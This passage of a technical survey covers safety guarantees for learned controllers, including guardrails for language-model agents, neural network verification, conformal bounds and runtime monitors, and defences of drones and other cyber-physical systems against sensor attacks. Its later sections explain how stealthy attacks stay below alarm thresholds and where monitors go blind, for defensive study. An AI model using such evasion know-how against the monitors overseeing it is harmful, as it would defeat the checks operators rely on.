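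The safe-arrival policy of Yun and colleagues is a reach-avoid policy, but it starts from states that already satisfy the constraints, so it offers no guarantee for a quadrotor that a gust has pushed above its altitude limit. I think the practical answer is to forbid only irreversible harm, such as a collision, and to treat every other constraint as defining a region that the system may leave but must return to.

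### Constraints that geometry cannot express

Distance to a lorry is easy to write as a formula, but many hazards depend on what objects are and what people will do with them. In an example from *Human-AI Safety* (2024), an assistant advising someone should specify a microwave-safe bowl, because the hazard depends on the type of bowl and not its position.

In 2024 Brunke and colleagues proposed a semantic safety filter that converts hazards into regions a robot arm must avoid. A language model lists unsafe relationships among the objects in view, such as a cup of water above a laptop, and barrier functions keep the arm out of the corresponding regions. The barrier condition can guarantee that the cup stays out of the marked space, but not that the vision system located the laptop correctly or that the language model listed every hazard.

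*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents, which act by producing text. Guardrails usually block outputs they classify as unsafe, but when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer is itself dangerous. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes such as collisions. It estimates how close each proposed action will eventually bring the agent to failure and substitutes a safer action when necessary. Because it works only on text descriptions and outputs, the same guardrail can protect different agents.

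In a simulated driving task, ReGuard's recovery policy reached the goal safely 77% of the time and failed 19% of the time. A version with direct access to the car's true position succeeded 85% of the time and failed 13% of the time. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, an early GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded 40% of the time, though current models are much stronger. Pandya and colleagues also trained a conventional guardrail that stopped the simulation when the next action would cause a crash. It had the fewest failures because stopping the simulation prevented crashes, but it had no more successes than the unprotected agent. Adding a recovery policy to this guardrail hardly helped, since by the time it raised an alarm, it was often too late to prevent a crash.

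ReGuard, a learned safeguard, has the same problem as one that overestimates a car's brakes on an icy road. It overestimated its own recovery policy, flagging only 56% of the actions from which that policy went on to fail.

Pandya and colleagues keep little of the guarantee beyond the definition of the safe set. They define this set exactly, as the states from which some policy avoids failure forever, but they approximate it with a neural network and give no bound on the error. Their equation also averages over possible next observations, whereas reachability uses the worst case, so a positive average margin can include outcomes that fail. Training needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which is available for cars and shopping carts but not for most of what such agents do. Engineers therefore have only failure rates measured in test conditions.

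A safeguard can give a stronger guarantee when part of the goal can be stated as an exact rule. In another test, ReGuard had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout, and it succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. A few lines of ordinary code could block every checkout above $50, but on its own this check would often leave the customer with nothing. The two could be combined as in Simplex. ReGuard would remove items early enough for most purchases to go through, and the fixed check would block any cart still over $50.

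## What can be proved about a neural network inside the loop?

A neural network in a control loop is too complicated to check by reading it, so engineers make claims about it that vary in strength. They may prove that a property holds for every state in a region, show that it holds with a stated probability, or report that it held in tests.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, made weaker claims for larger simulated systems. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, they proved that the controller recovers from every state in a region. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, they sampled more than a million flights, and all of them converged on the target. If three starts in a million led to failure, a random sample of that size would have a 95% chance of including one. But longer searches often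 still found states that violated the conditions for a proof, and the states caused by a gust or an attacker are not a random sample.

### Training a certificate with counterexamples

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at its target, but engineers must first find one. For the toy drone, $V = x^2$ works. For a complicated machine controlled by a neural network, engineers can train a second network to serve as $V$, usually together with the policy. The training penalises both networks at any sampled state where $V$ is not positive or does not fall.

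Good results on the samples are not a proof. Suppose a learned policy for the toy drone works everywhere except between 2.2 and 2.4 metres from the line, where it commands no correction. In still air, a drone that stops in that band stays there. If the training states are half a metre apart, $V$ falls at all of them, so training never reveals the fault.

Counterexample-guided training searches for such faults. A search program starts from many random states and moves each one towards a worse violation until it finds a failure at, say, 2.3 metres. The engineer adds this state to the training data, retrains both networks and searches again. When the search finds nothing more, a verifier tries to prove that the whole region is free of violations. Any violation it finds also goes into the training data. According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Chang and colleagues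 popularised this joint training of a controller and a Lyapunov function.

Counterexample training depends heavily on its starting point. Li and colleagues tested the two stages of their method separately on the cart and pole. Counterexample training from scratch never produced a controller that passed even the sampled tests. The other stage, which estimates the region of recovery, produced controllers that passed every sampled test, but the verifier could not complete a proof for any of them. The two stages together gave a proof in all five training runs.

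Engineers use much the same method to train a barrier function $h$, which proves that a system stays out of forbidden states. The verifier then has to show that $h$ doesn't fall too fast anywhere in the safe region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) identifies the heavy computation required for this check as the main drawback of learning $h$.

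### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Two neurons are enough to reproduce the toy drone's policy $u = -0.5x$:

$$n_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad n_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad u = -0.5\,n_1 + 0.5\,n_2.$$

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a drone anywhere within 2 metres of its line will still be within 2 metres a second later, in still air. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each operation. Both neurons lie between 0 and 2, so $u$ lies between −1 and 1, and the next position $x + u$ lies between −3 and 3. The proof fails, although the drone ends up between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic does not account for $u$ being negative whenever $x$ is positive, so its bounds include a drone at 2 metres that moves another metre outwards.

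Splitting the strip at the centre line fixes this. On the right half, $n_2$ is 0 and $u$ lies between −1 and 0, so the next position lies between −1 and 2. On the left half, the next position lies between −2 and 1. Both ranges are inside the strip, which completes the proof.

Linear bounds do better by keeping each limit as a formula in $x$. Between −2 and 2, the first neuron lies between the lines $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 1$, and the second between $-0.5x$ and $-0.5x + 1$. Putting these into the formula for $u$ gives

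$$0.5x - 0.5 \;\le\; x + u \;\le\; 0.5x + 0.5,$$

so the next position lies between −1.5 and 1.5, without any splitting.

| Method | Whole strip at once | Split at the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −3 to 3 | −2 to 2 |
| Linear bounds | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1 to 1 (exact) |

Wind makes the proof harder because it requires tighter bounds. If gusts can add as much as 0.9 metres, linear bounds still need only the one split, but interval arithmetic needs pieces no wider than 0.2 metres near the edges of the strip. Cutting the whole strip that finely gives 20 pieces. As with a reachability grid, each added state variable multiplies the number of boxes to check.

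Verifiers save work by splitting only the boxes they cannot settle. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier combines splitting with linear bounds. The verifier first searches for a counterexample, then tries one quick pass of bounds, and only then starts splitting, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", which is neither a proof nor evidence of a fault.

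The verifier works on boxes, but the region that a Lyapunov function protects, $V < \rho$, is rarely a box. Requiring $V$ to fall throughout a surrounding box $B$ would reject many good controllers. The tutorial by Li and colleagues instead gives a condition that every state in the box must meet. With $x^+$ for the next state, it is

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad \text{or} \quad \big[\,V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \;\text{ and }\; x^+ \in B\,\big].$$

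States outside the protected region pass the check automatically. Inside it, $V$ must shrink by at least a fraction $\kappa$ at each step and the system must stay in the box. The engineer can also use this rate of decrease to prove a recovery deadline. If $\kappa = 0.1$, $V$ falls to less than a hundredth of its starting value within 44 steps, and the engineer can convert that value into a distance from the target.

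The tutorial also describes certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Networks trained this way tend to have tighter bounds. For a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, the verifier finished five times faster on a network trained this way than on one trained on counterexamples.

### The largest verified systems

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) verifies controllers for systems with up to eight state variables, among the largest proofs of this kind. Its proofs allow for bounded disturbances, so they show that the system settles near its target instead of exactly on it. The table compares its computing times with those in the two-stage study.

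| System | State variables | What the verifier proved | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and similar | 2 | Settles near the target | 3–4 seconds | Li and colleagues |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Settles near the target | 21 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Never leaves one set | 58 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Settles near the target despite disturbances | 13 seconds | Wei and colleagues |
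| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Settles near the target despite disturbances | 8 minutes | Wei and colleagues |
| Robot arm | 8 | Settles near the target despite disturbances | 9.5 hours | Wei and colleagues |

The times for Wei and colleagues are for the slowest check, which is that $V$ falls. The two sets of times are not directly comparable because the networks and regions differ, but the fast times partly reflect a better method, which limits how sharply the network's output can curve. The verifier can then use the slope at the centre of a box to predict values across the rest of the box. For eight variables and an accuracy of 0.001, the worst-case number of boxes, ignoring constants, is about $10^{24}$ without slopes and $10^{12}$ with them. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Larger networks also take longer to verify. For the cart and pole, going from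 two layers to four in the Lyapunov network raised the time from 13 to 78 seconds.

A proof may cover only a small region of states. For a cart and pole, Li and colleagues certified a region about 330 times larger than the best earlier one, but it filled less than 1% of the box of states they used for training. The region's size matters as much for resilience as the proof itself, because the proof covers recovery from a gust only if the gust leaves the system inside the region.

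Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, estimate the set of states from which a system can recover. To cover more states, they add an outer layer, tested only on samples, to a core verified by proof. Together, the core and outer layer covered 72% of the states from which a wheeled robot recovered in simulation on a circular path, and 83% on a wavy one. For a planar quadrotor, they covered 19%. An operator could use the outer layer for planning but switch to a backup when the system leaves the core.

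Engineers can sometimes avoid the search for a certificate by training a network to imitate a controller that already has a proof. Schoellig and colleagues list safety margins as one way to satisfy constraints despite imitation errors. Engineers can then treat the imitation error as one more disturbance.

### Conformal prediction

When a bound cannot be proved for every state, conformal prediction can provide one that holds with a stated probability. It does not require knowing how the network works or assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

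Suppose a crew makes 99 calibration flights and records the largest prediction error on each. To allow a 5% chance of error, they sort the 99 values and use the 95th smallest as the bound. In general, for $n$ runs and an allowed error $\delta$, the position in the sorted list is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95.$$

The argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 flights (the 99 calibration flights and the next one) is equally likely. The next flight's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%.

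The number of runs limits how small the allowed error can be. With 99 runs, the crew can allow an error of 1% by using the largest value they recorded as the bound. An allowed error of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs. With fewer, the only valid bound is infinite.

The 95% is also an average over all kinds of flight. If one flight in twenty meets a storm, the bound could fail in every storm and still hold 95% of the time. This is a serious weakness for a resilience goal, which is mostly about rare events. The crew can calibrate separately for storms, but then they need at least 19 storm flights for a 95% bound.

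### How a controller breaks its own guarantee

A controller that acts on its own predictions can make new flights differ from the calibration flights. Suppose a planner compares ten routes that all pass equally far from a building. On each route, the model has an independent 5% chance of overestimating the clearance by more than the bound. The planner picks the route with the largest predicted clearance, which is the one with the largest overestimate. The chance that the chosen route exceeds the bound is

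$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

A small bound can also change later flights, because the crew may then let the drone fly faster and closer to buildings, where the model may be less accurate. A worn motor, a new payload or a change of season can break exchangeability without any change to the software.

One solution is to hold the bound and the controller constant, then collect new calibration runs with that exact combination, so that the data include the effects of the planner's choices. Every change to the controller then requires another set of flights, and someone has to keep those flights safe before the new bound exists.

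If only the mix of conditions has changed, weighting the old runs, as Tibshirani and colleagues described in 2019, takes less work than collecting new ones. Suppose 10 of the 99 calibration flights were windy, but 30% of future flights will be. Each windy flight then gets a weight of 3 and each calm one about 0.79. The weighted flights provide only about as much information as 69 unweighted ones. The crew must also know the new mix to set the weights, and weighting cannot help with a kind of wind that never occurred during calibration.

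The crew can also allow for a change they cannot describe. If no event's probability has changed by more than 4 percentage points, using the largest of the 99 errors instead of the 95th smallest keeps the 95% guarantee. The bound is wider, so the drone flies more cautiously. If the change could be 5 points or more, this method cannot give a 95% guarantee.

In 2021 Gibbs and Candès proposed adjusting the bound during operation, widening it after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. The miss rate then approaches 5% over the long run, no matter how conditions change. But the guarantee covers only this average. After a motor failure, many misses could occur in a row, and the first might cause a crash.

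### When the state comes from a camera

Everything so far assumes that the controller knows the system's state. Many machines have to infer it from images with a neural network, which makes verification harder because an engineer can write down the range of positions a drone may occupy, but not the set of all images its camera may take from them. A verifier can prove that changing each pixel slightly will not change the position estimate much. That proof does not show that the original estimate was right, and it does not cover larger changes to the image, such as those caused by fog.

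In 2021 Katz and colleagues verified a neural network controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. They trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, then verified the two networks together. This reduced the inputs to the verification problem from thousands of pixels to a few variables. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include every shadow or patch of snow.

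Another approach is to treat the camera's mistakes as bounded measurement errors. If the toy drone's position estimate is off by $e_k$, the closed loop becomes

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,(x_k + e_k) + w_k = 0.5\,x_k - 0.5\,e_k + w_k.$$

If gusts push the drone by up to 1 metre and its position estimates are within 0.3 metres of the truth, the drone ends up within 2.3 metres of its line, compared with 2 metres if the estimates were perfect. The crew can get the 0.3-metre error bound by applying conformal prediction to data from flights on which a separate system recorded the true position. The 2.3-metre limit is then proved for every estimation error up to 0.3 metres, and the error stays within that bound with a stated probability.

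### *Pixels to Proofs*

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, plan from images without estimating physical positions. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers (12 for two of their main tasks). These numbers and their change since the previous image form the latent state. A second network, the world model, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.

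They then measure the world model's prediction errors on recorded data and use conformal prediction to set a bound on them. The planner places a tube around each plan to allow for errors up to that bound, and chooses actions that keep the whole tube safe. A classifier with its own conformal threshold labels latent states as safe or unsafe. The planner also keeps the tube inside the part of the latent space that the calibration data covered.

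The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the latent states and actions stay in their tubes for one planning horizon. If the horizon has $T$ steps, the bound at each step may fail with probability at most $\delta/T$. A 10-step plan with a total allowed failure probability of 10% therefore needs a bound that holds with 99% probability at each step.

Nath and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with a safety constraint, using 35 starts for each. In the first, a two-joint arm had to avoid a range of angles. In the second, a gripper had to move a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and in the third, two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of runs that were safe and reached the goal.

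| Task | Full method | Better of two versions without tubes | Learned reachability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Cube | 94 | 28 | 0 |
| Rope | 89 | 69 | 37 |

The tubes help on the harder tasks. On the rope task, the full method was safe in all 35 runs but missed the goal in four. The versions without tubes reached the goal slightly more often but hit the obstacle in at least 22% of their runs. With only 35 runs, the full method's true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence.

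The guarantee is weaker than the test results. The allowed error was 10% for the arm and cube and 40% for the rope, but the paper does not specify whether this applies to each step or to the whole horizon. If it applies to the horizon, the guarantee for the rope is only 60%. If it applies to each step, the total over ten steps is 100% for the cube and more than 100% for the rope, so the theorem guarantees nothing for either.

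The theorem also covers latent states, not the physical rope. If the classifier misses a violation, the rope can hit the obstacle even though the tube stays within the states that the classifier accepts. The theorem does not include the probability of such a miss. The planner treats the world model as linear near the plan, and the proof does not account for the resulting error.

Exchangeability is also doubtful, because the calibration data came from expert policies and scripted movements, while the planner chooses its own actions. The main text describes the data as held out, but an appendix describes them as coming from the recordings used for training. If the networks trained on the same transitions, their calibration errors would probably be too small.

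The method is also slow. Each step took 0.36 seconds for the arm and cube and 0.65 seconds for the rope, although the cube and rope were recorded at 20 images a second. In a hardware experiment, two arms stretched a rope to match a goal image, but they used the ordinary planner, without tubes or safety constraints. The experiment shows the world model works on a real robot, but it did not test the guarantee.

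### A proof about a model is not a proof about the machine

The strongest claims in this field still concern mathematical models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which verifiers check a neural controller for a planar quadrotor. A small neural network stands in for the quadrotor by approximating its equations of motion, which makes verification easier. Those equations only approximate a real drone, so a correct proof could still fail to apply to any physical machine.

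Engineers can partly close this gap by bounding the model's error and including it among the disturbances that the proof must cover. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* describes work by Zhou and colleagues that uses the same idea to extend a proof about a learned model to the true system.

Wear or weather can still make the bound false. Kushwaha and Biron say it is an open problem whether certificates for learned Lyapunov functions remain valid under approximation and changed conditions. But a proof requires engineers to state their assumptions, and software can monitor some of them during operation.

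### What a monitor can detect

A monitor for the toy drone could compare each predicted position with the measured one and raise an alarm if they differ by more than the model error bound, say 0.2 metres. It could also check that the drone is still inside the verified region. For a camera, it could measure how far each new image's latent state is from the calibration data. The alarm threshold has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Nath and colleagues draw the boundary of their familiar region so that it contains 90% of the calibration data. This suits a planner, but a monitor with the same boundary would raise an alarm on one ordinary image in ten.

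An alarm based on prediction error can detect some faults too late. If a motor has lost half its effectiveness, the prediction error is half the commanded correction, so both are small when the drone is near its line. In still air, the alarm sounds only when the drone is more than 0.8 metres from the line, which is when it needs the lost thrust.

A gradual rise in the error rate is also slow to detect. Suppose a bound should fail on 5% of flights, and the monitor raises an alarm after three failures in ten flights. If the bound is correct, the chance of a false alarm in ten flights is about 1%. If the failure rate has risen to 20%, the monitor has only a 32% chance of detecting it within ten flights.

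A monitor cannot detect an error that affects the prediction and the measurement equally. If the position reported by a faulty receiver drifts by 0.1 metres a second, each new measurement stays within 0.2 metres of the prediction. After 17 minutes, the drone is 100 metres off course and the monitor has not raised an alarm. Only an independent measurement, such as a camera recognising a landmark, would reveal the error.

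An alarm is useful only if the system can still do something safe, so the backup must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. The fixed policy $u_k = -0.5\,x_k$ can serve as a backup for a worn motor but not for a failed camera, because it requires a measurement of $x_k$. If the camera fails, the drone would need a backup that uses other sensors, such as a slow descent using its altimeter and gyroscopes.

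## What changes when the disturbance is a deliberate attack?

Most of the proofs so far assume a limit on how large a disturbance can be or how often it occurs. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) point out that neither assumption fits someone trying to cause harm.

An attacker can also choose when to act. Suppose a drone spends 1% of its flight between two buildings, where a brief position error of 5 metres would cause a crash. A receiver fault at a random moment has a 1% chance of happening there, but an attacker can wait until the drone is between the buildings before causing the error.

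Attackers also adapt to defences. Ukraine greatly strengthened its power grid after a malware attack in 2015, and the grid withstood the first attacks of the current war surprisingly well. Bagchi and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that the attackers drew on knowledge of those defences in 2024 and 2025, when they combined cyberattacks with strikes on energy infrastructure. These attacks left Ukraine with about a third of its pre-invasion generating capacity.

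Ordinary redundancy protects less against a deliberate attack than against random faults. If three controllers each fail independently once in a thousand flights, all three fail together once in a billion flights. But if they run the same software, a single flaw may let an attacker take over all three. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues add in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning* that a hijacked controller gives no obvious fault signal, because it keeps running and issuing commands.

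Safety filters and Simplex switching depend on measurements too. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a drone with a false position estimate can take a series of actions that all appear safe and still end up somewhere dangerous.

### What the attacker can touch, know and change

A threat model defines which attacks a defence must handle by specifying what the attacker can access, what they know about the system, and how much they can change. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, divide the possible targets into sensors, actuators, controllers and the communication links between them. An attacker can reach a sensor through software or through the physical world, for example with radio signals or sound. Conventional security software cannot easily detect a physical attack.

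*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows a vehicle's hardware and software and can attack at any point in its mission, but who can falsify only one sensor at a time and cannot alter the software. The attacker in *ARMOR* works from fixed locations and cannot attack the motors. Fawzi and colleagues let the attacker send any values, but only through a limited number of sensors, and the attacker cannot switch sensors partway through.

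These differences matter more than the success rates that papers report, because a drone that survives every attack on one sensor might still crash when an attacker falsifies data from two.

### How many false sensors can a system tolerate?

Suppose the toy drone has two position sensors, and one reads 0 metres while the other reads 100. No algorithm can work out from these readings alone which one is false, so the drone can detect the attack but cannot correct for it.

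With a third sensor, the readings might be 0, 0 and 100. If at most one reading is false, the drone must be at 0, because a position of 100 would make two readings false.

Fawzi and colleagues prove the general rule for linear systems without noise. Let the state follow $x_{t+1} = A x_t$ and let the sensors report $y_t = C x_t + e_t$, where $e_t$ is the attack and is zero for every honest sensor. A computer can recover the state from $T$ rounds of measurements, whichever $s$ sensors are false, exactly when

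$$\big|\,\text{supp}(Cz) \cup \text{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \text{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\big| > 2s \quad \text{for every } z \ne 0,$$

where "supp" means the set of sensors with a nonzero entry. In words: any two different states must give different readings on more than $2s$ sensors. If they differ on only $2s$, an attacker can falsify half of those sensors and make the two states indistinguishable. Put another way, the remaining sensors must still determine the state after an engineer removes any $2s$ of them.

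For almost all systems with $p$ sensors, the largest number of sensors that can give false readings without defeating the system is $\lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil$. This is 0 for two sensors, 1 for three or four, and 2 for five. Taking more rounds of measurements than there are state variables does not raise the limit. Fawzi and colleagues also show that a different controller does not raise it, because if any controller can stabilise the system despite the attacks, it is also possible to estimate the state despite them.

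"Almost all" leaves out some ordinary designs. A drone with three sensors, two for position and one for speed, cannot tolerate even one false sensor, because the speed sensor alone cannot show where the drone is. Three satellite receivers on one drone also provide little protection, because a single transmitter can deceive them all.

Real sensors are noisy, so even uncompromised readings never agree exactly. A drone with three position sensors can handle this by using the median reading. If at most one sensor is compromised and the other readings are within 0.3 metres of the truth, the median either equals an uncompromised reading or lies between two of them, so it is also within 0.3 metres. The attack then causes only a bounded measurement error, however far off the false reading is. With gusts of up to 1 metre, the toy drone stays within 2.3 metres of its line, as it did with an uncompromised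 camera of the same accuracy.

Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is harder in larger systems. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Fawzi and colleagues solve an easier problem, minimising the total size of the disagreements instead of their number. For three position sensors, this gives the median. In general, this method is fast but may tolerate fewer false sensors. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) cites a later polynomial-time solution, which presumably covers only special cases.

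### Attacks below the alarm threshold

Many systems lack enough independent sensors for a vote, so they monitor the prediction error $r_k$, or residual. A chi-square detector, one of the standard choices, raises an alarm when

$$\frac{r_k^2}{\sigma^2} > \tau^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the residual's normal standard deviation and $\tau$ sets the threshold.

Suppose the toy drone checks its position once a second, with $\sigma = 0.1$ metres, and corrects its position estimate by half of each residual. An attacker who knows the design might keep the residual just below the threshold. The estimate then shifts by half the threshold every second, and the controller moves the drone the same distance in the opposite direction. The table assumes that residuals in normal operation are independent and follow a bell curve.

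| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Undetected drift in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 metres | 6 minutes | 9 metres |
| 0.4 metres | 4.4 hours | 12 metres |
| 0.5 metres | 20 days | 15 metres |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 metres makes false alarms about 4,700 times rarer and increases the drift by only two-thirds. But none of these settings limits the total drift, which grows for as long as the attack lasts.

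A detector that adds up residuals over time can detect smaller errors if they persist. But it must ignore some small average error, say 0.05 metres, or ordinary model error would set it off. An attacker who keeps the average error at 0.05 metres can still move the drone 1.5 metres a minute.

Engineers can reduce the damage from an attack by choosing a different controller. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes controllers that behave identically in normal operation but respond differently to false data. For each one, it calculates the reachable set, every state that disturbances and a stealthy attack could produce, and picks the controller with the smallest set. This choice doesn't affect normal performance, but a small set can still include unsafe states.

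An independent reference helps more. In simulations described in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), false satellite positions moved by at most a centimetre a second for 400 seconds. Drones with a trusted position reference kept their error to about 0.45 metres. Drones that had no reference of their own but measured their distance to neighbours did almost as well, with an error of 0.56 metres.

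### What learned detectors add

A learned model can predict normal behaviour that is too complicated to describe with equations. More accurate predictions produce smaller residuals, so engineers can lower the detection threshold without causing more false alarms. Lu and colleagues describe a pair of networks trained together. The first generates realistic system states, and the second learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the second detects attacks and the first estimates the system's true state during an attack. Other learned detectors estimate when an attack began, which is useful for recovery.

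Researchers tested the paired networks on a vehicle's battery manager, using attacks that swapped the battery for a weaker one or added random noise to every sensor. Neither attack was designed to avoid detection. A learned detector cannot identify an attack whose false readings could also have come from a healthy system. Lu and colleagues cite work on such attacks that proposes issuing conservative warnings before the worst undetected attack could make the system unsafe.

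*TRACER* (2026), a recovery method for cars with adaptive cruise control, triggered recovery in all ten trials of each of six attack scenarios. With ten trials per scenario, the true detection rate for any one scenario could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that always raises an alarm would also detect every attack.

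### Recovering from a false sensor

A drone may have only seconds to act after an alarm. Cardenas notes in *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan* that the usual response to a cyberattack relies on human analysts and can take hours or days. A chemical reactor under attack might explode before an analyst understands what is happening, so the first response has to be automatic.

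The system first identifies which sensors are giving false readings. Some older recovery methods assume that every sensor is compromised and ignore them all. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) argues that this causes unnecessary failures when the attack affects only one or a few sensors. For example, a drone receiving a false satellite position can still use its gyroscope and altimeter.

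Next, the system reconstructs its current state by starting from a trusted stored state and using the model to calculate how its commands have moved it since then. The stored state must predate the attack, not just the alarm. If detection takes 5 seconds, a state stored 3 seconds before the alarm may already be false.

Each second of this calculation adds error, so recovery has a deadline. Suppose wind and model error add at most 0.1 metres of error per second, and the drone is 20 seconds from a clear landing circle with a 3-metre radius when the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds 5 seconds after the attack begins, the error on arrival is at most 2.5 metres and the landing is safe. If the alarm takes 15 seconds, the error could reach 3.5 metres, and the drone might land outside the circle.

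The system then plans a path to safety. In the basic version that Lu and colleagues describe, a recovery controller solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} J \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \quad x_t \in X_{\text{safe}}, \quad x_T \in X_{\text{target}}.$$

The vehicle must stay safe throughout and reach the target set by step $T$. An extra constraint can require it to remain there for a further period, which corresponds to the durability part of a resilience goal. The planner can allow for the growing error by shrinking the target set, much as a tube-based controller tightens its limits.

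Finally, the system has to decide when to resume its mission. If it relies on the satellite signal again too soon, the attack starts over. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) requires a recovery path that does not expose the system to further attack. For a drone, this might mean a route that avoids the area where the false signal began.

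*A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows how strict these deadlines can be. In a simulated temperature-control system with three parts, two parts recovered in 0.0116 seconds, but the third, which needed 0.140 seconds, failed to recover, and the average temperature fell below the safe limit. When recovery times met the theorem's condition, the system stayed safe and returned to an inner safe region within 3 seconds. The guarantee covers a second round of attacks only if that round begins after the system has returned to this region, so an attacker would want to strike earlier.

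An attack on the controller itself requires a different response, such as restarting it from a clean copy. Mertoguno and colleagues point out that machines move much more slowly than computers run, so a controller may be able to restart before the machine has moved far. Lu and colleagues describe a method that calculates how long a system will stay safe even if the attacker has full control, then schedules restarts within that time. If a hijacked drone can move at most 2 metres a second and is 6 metres from a wall, the restart must take less than 3 seconds, or even less if the drone needs time to stop.

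### Recovery rates in tests

SpecGuard combines these steps with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The rewards are scores on twelve mission rules written in signal temporal logic, including rules to stay more than 5 metres from obstacles and inside a permitted area. When a separate detector raises an alarm, SpecGuard reconstructs the state and the learned policy takes over from the normal controller.

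During training, ARMOR gives a "teacher" network the sensor readings and the true details of the attack, such as which sensor is false and by how much. The teacher compresses these into 20 numbers, which the flight policy uses to choose actions. A "student" network then learns to produce the same 20 numbers from the last 200 sensor readings alone. The student replaces the teacher in flight, and ARMOR has no separate alarm.

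The table shows the percentage of simulated missions that succeeded. In both papers, a mission succeeds if the vehicle ends within 5 metres of its destination.

| Method | Ordinary attacks | Stealthy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| Best earlier method in SpecGuard's tests | 46 | 43 |
| ARMOR | 88 | 80.7 |
| Adversarially trained policy in ARMOR's tests | 83 | 63.2 |

SpecGuard and ARMOR were tested against different simulated attacks, so the table does not show which is better. Neither crashed in these tests. SpecGuard failed to prevent about 14% of the rule violations the attacks were meant to cause, but it never broke the rules on collisions, boundaries or restricted areas.

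SpecGuard also ran 20 missions each on a real drone and a real rover. The drone recovered in 90% of its missions and the rover in all of them, without a crash. With only 20 missions, the drone's true recovery rate could be as low as 68%. The attacks used software to add constant or gradually changing errors to one sensor's readings at a time. The tests therefore show that the recovery policy works on real vehicles, but not how it would perform against an attacker who studied it to find its weakest point.

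Recovery times are harder to find than success rates. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) reports both for a vehicle that follows a line and sometimes loses sight of it. The vehicle recovered in 103 of 119 trials (87%), with a median recovery time of 3.26 seconds. One recovery in ten took more than 7.27 seconds. With a 3-second deadline, more than half of the trials would count as failures. The researchers caused the losses deliberately, but no attacker tried to prevent the vehicle from recovering.

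### When the safe area is no longer safe

Cardenas raises a more basic objection to these recovery plans, which is that they need a target chosen before the mission. Recovery fails if nobody loaded a target or if the target is no longer safe. For example, a field that was empty when it was chosen may have a football match on it when the drone arrives.

Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, propose two layers. The lower layer is a control-theoretic recovery controller like the ones above. The upper layer is a language model that can interpret images, and it chooses the target. It might, for example, choose the limits $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ in

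$$\{x : \theta_2 \le \theta_1^\top x \le \theta_3\},$$

where $\theta_1$ picks out the drone's altitude. Because the model could choose a target that is dangerous or out of reach, they also plan a verifier to check each target before the controller uses it.

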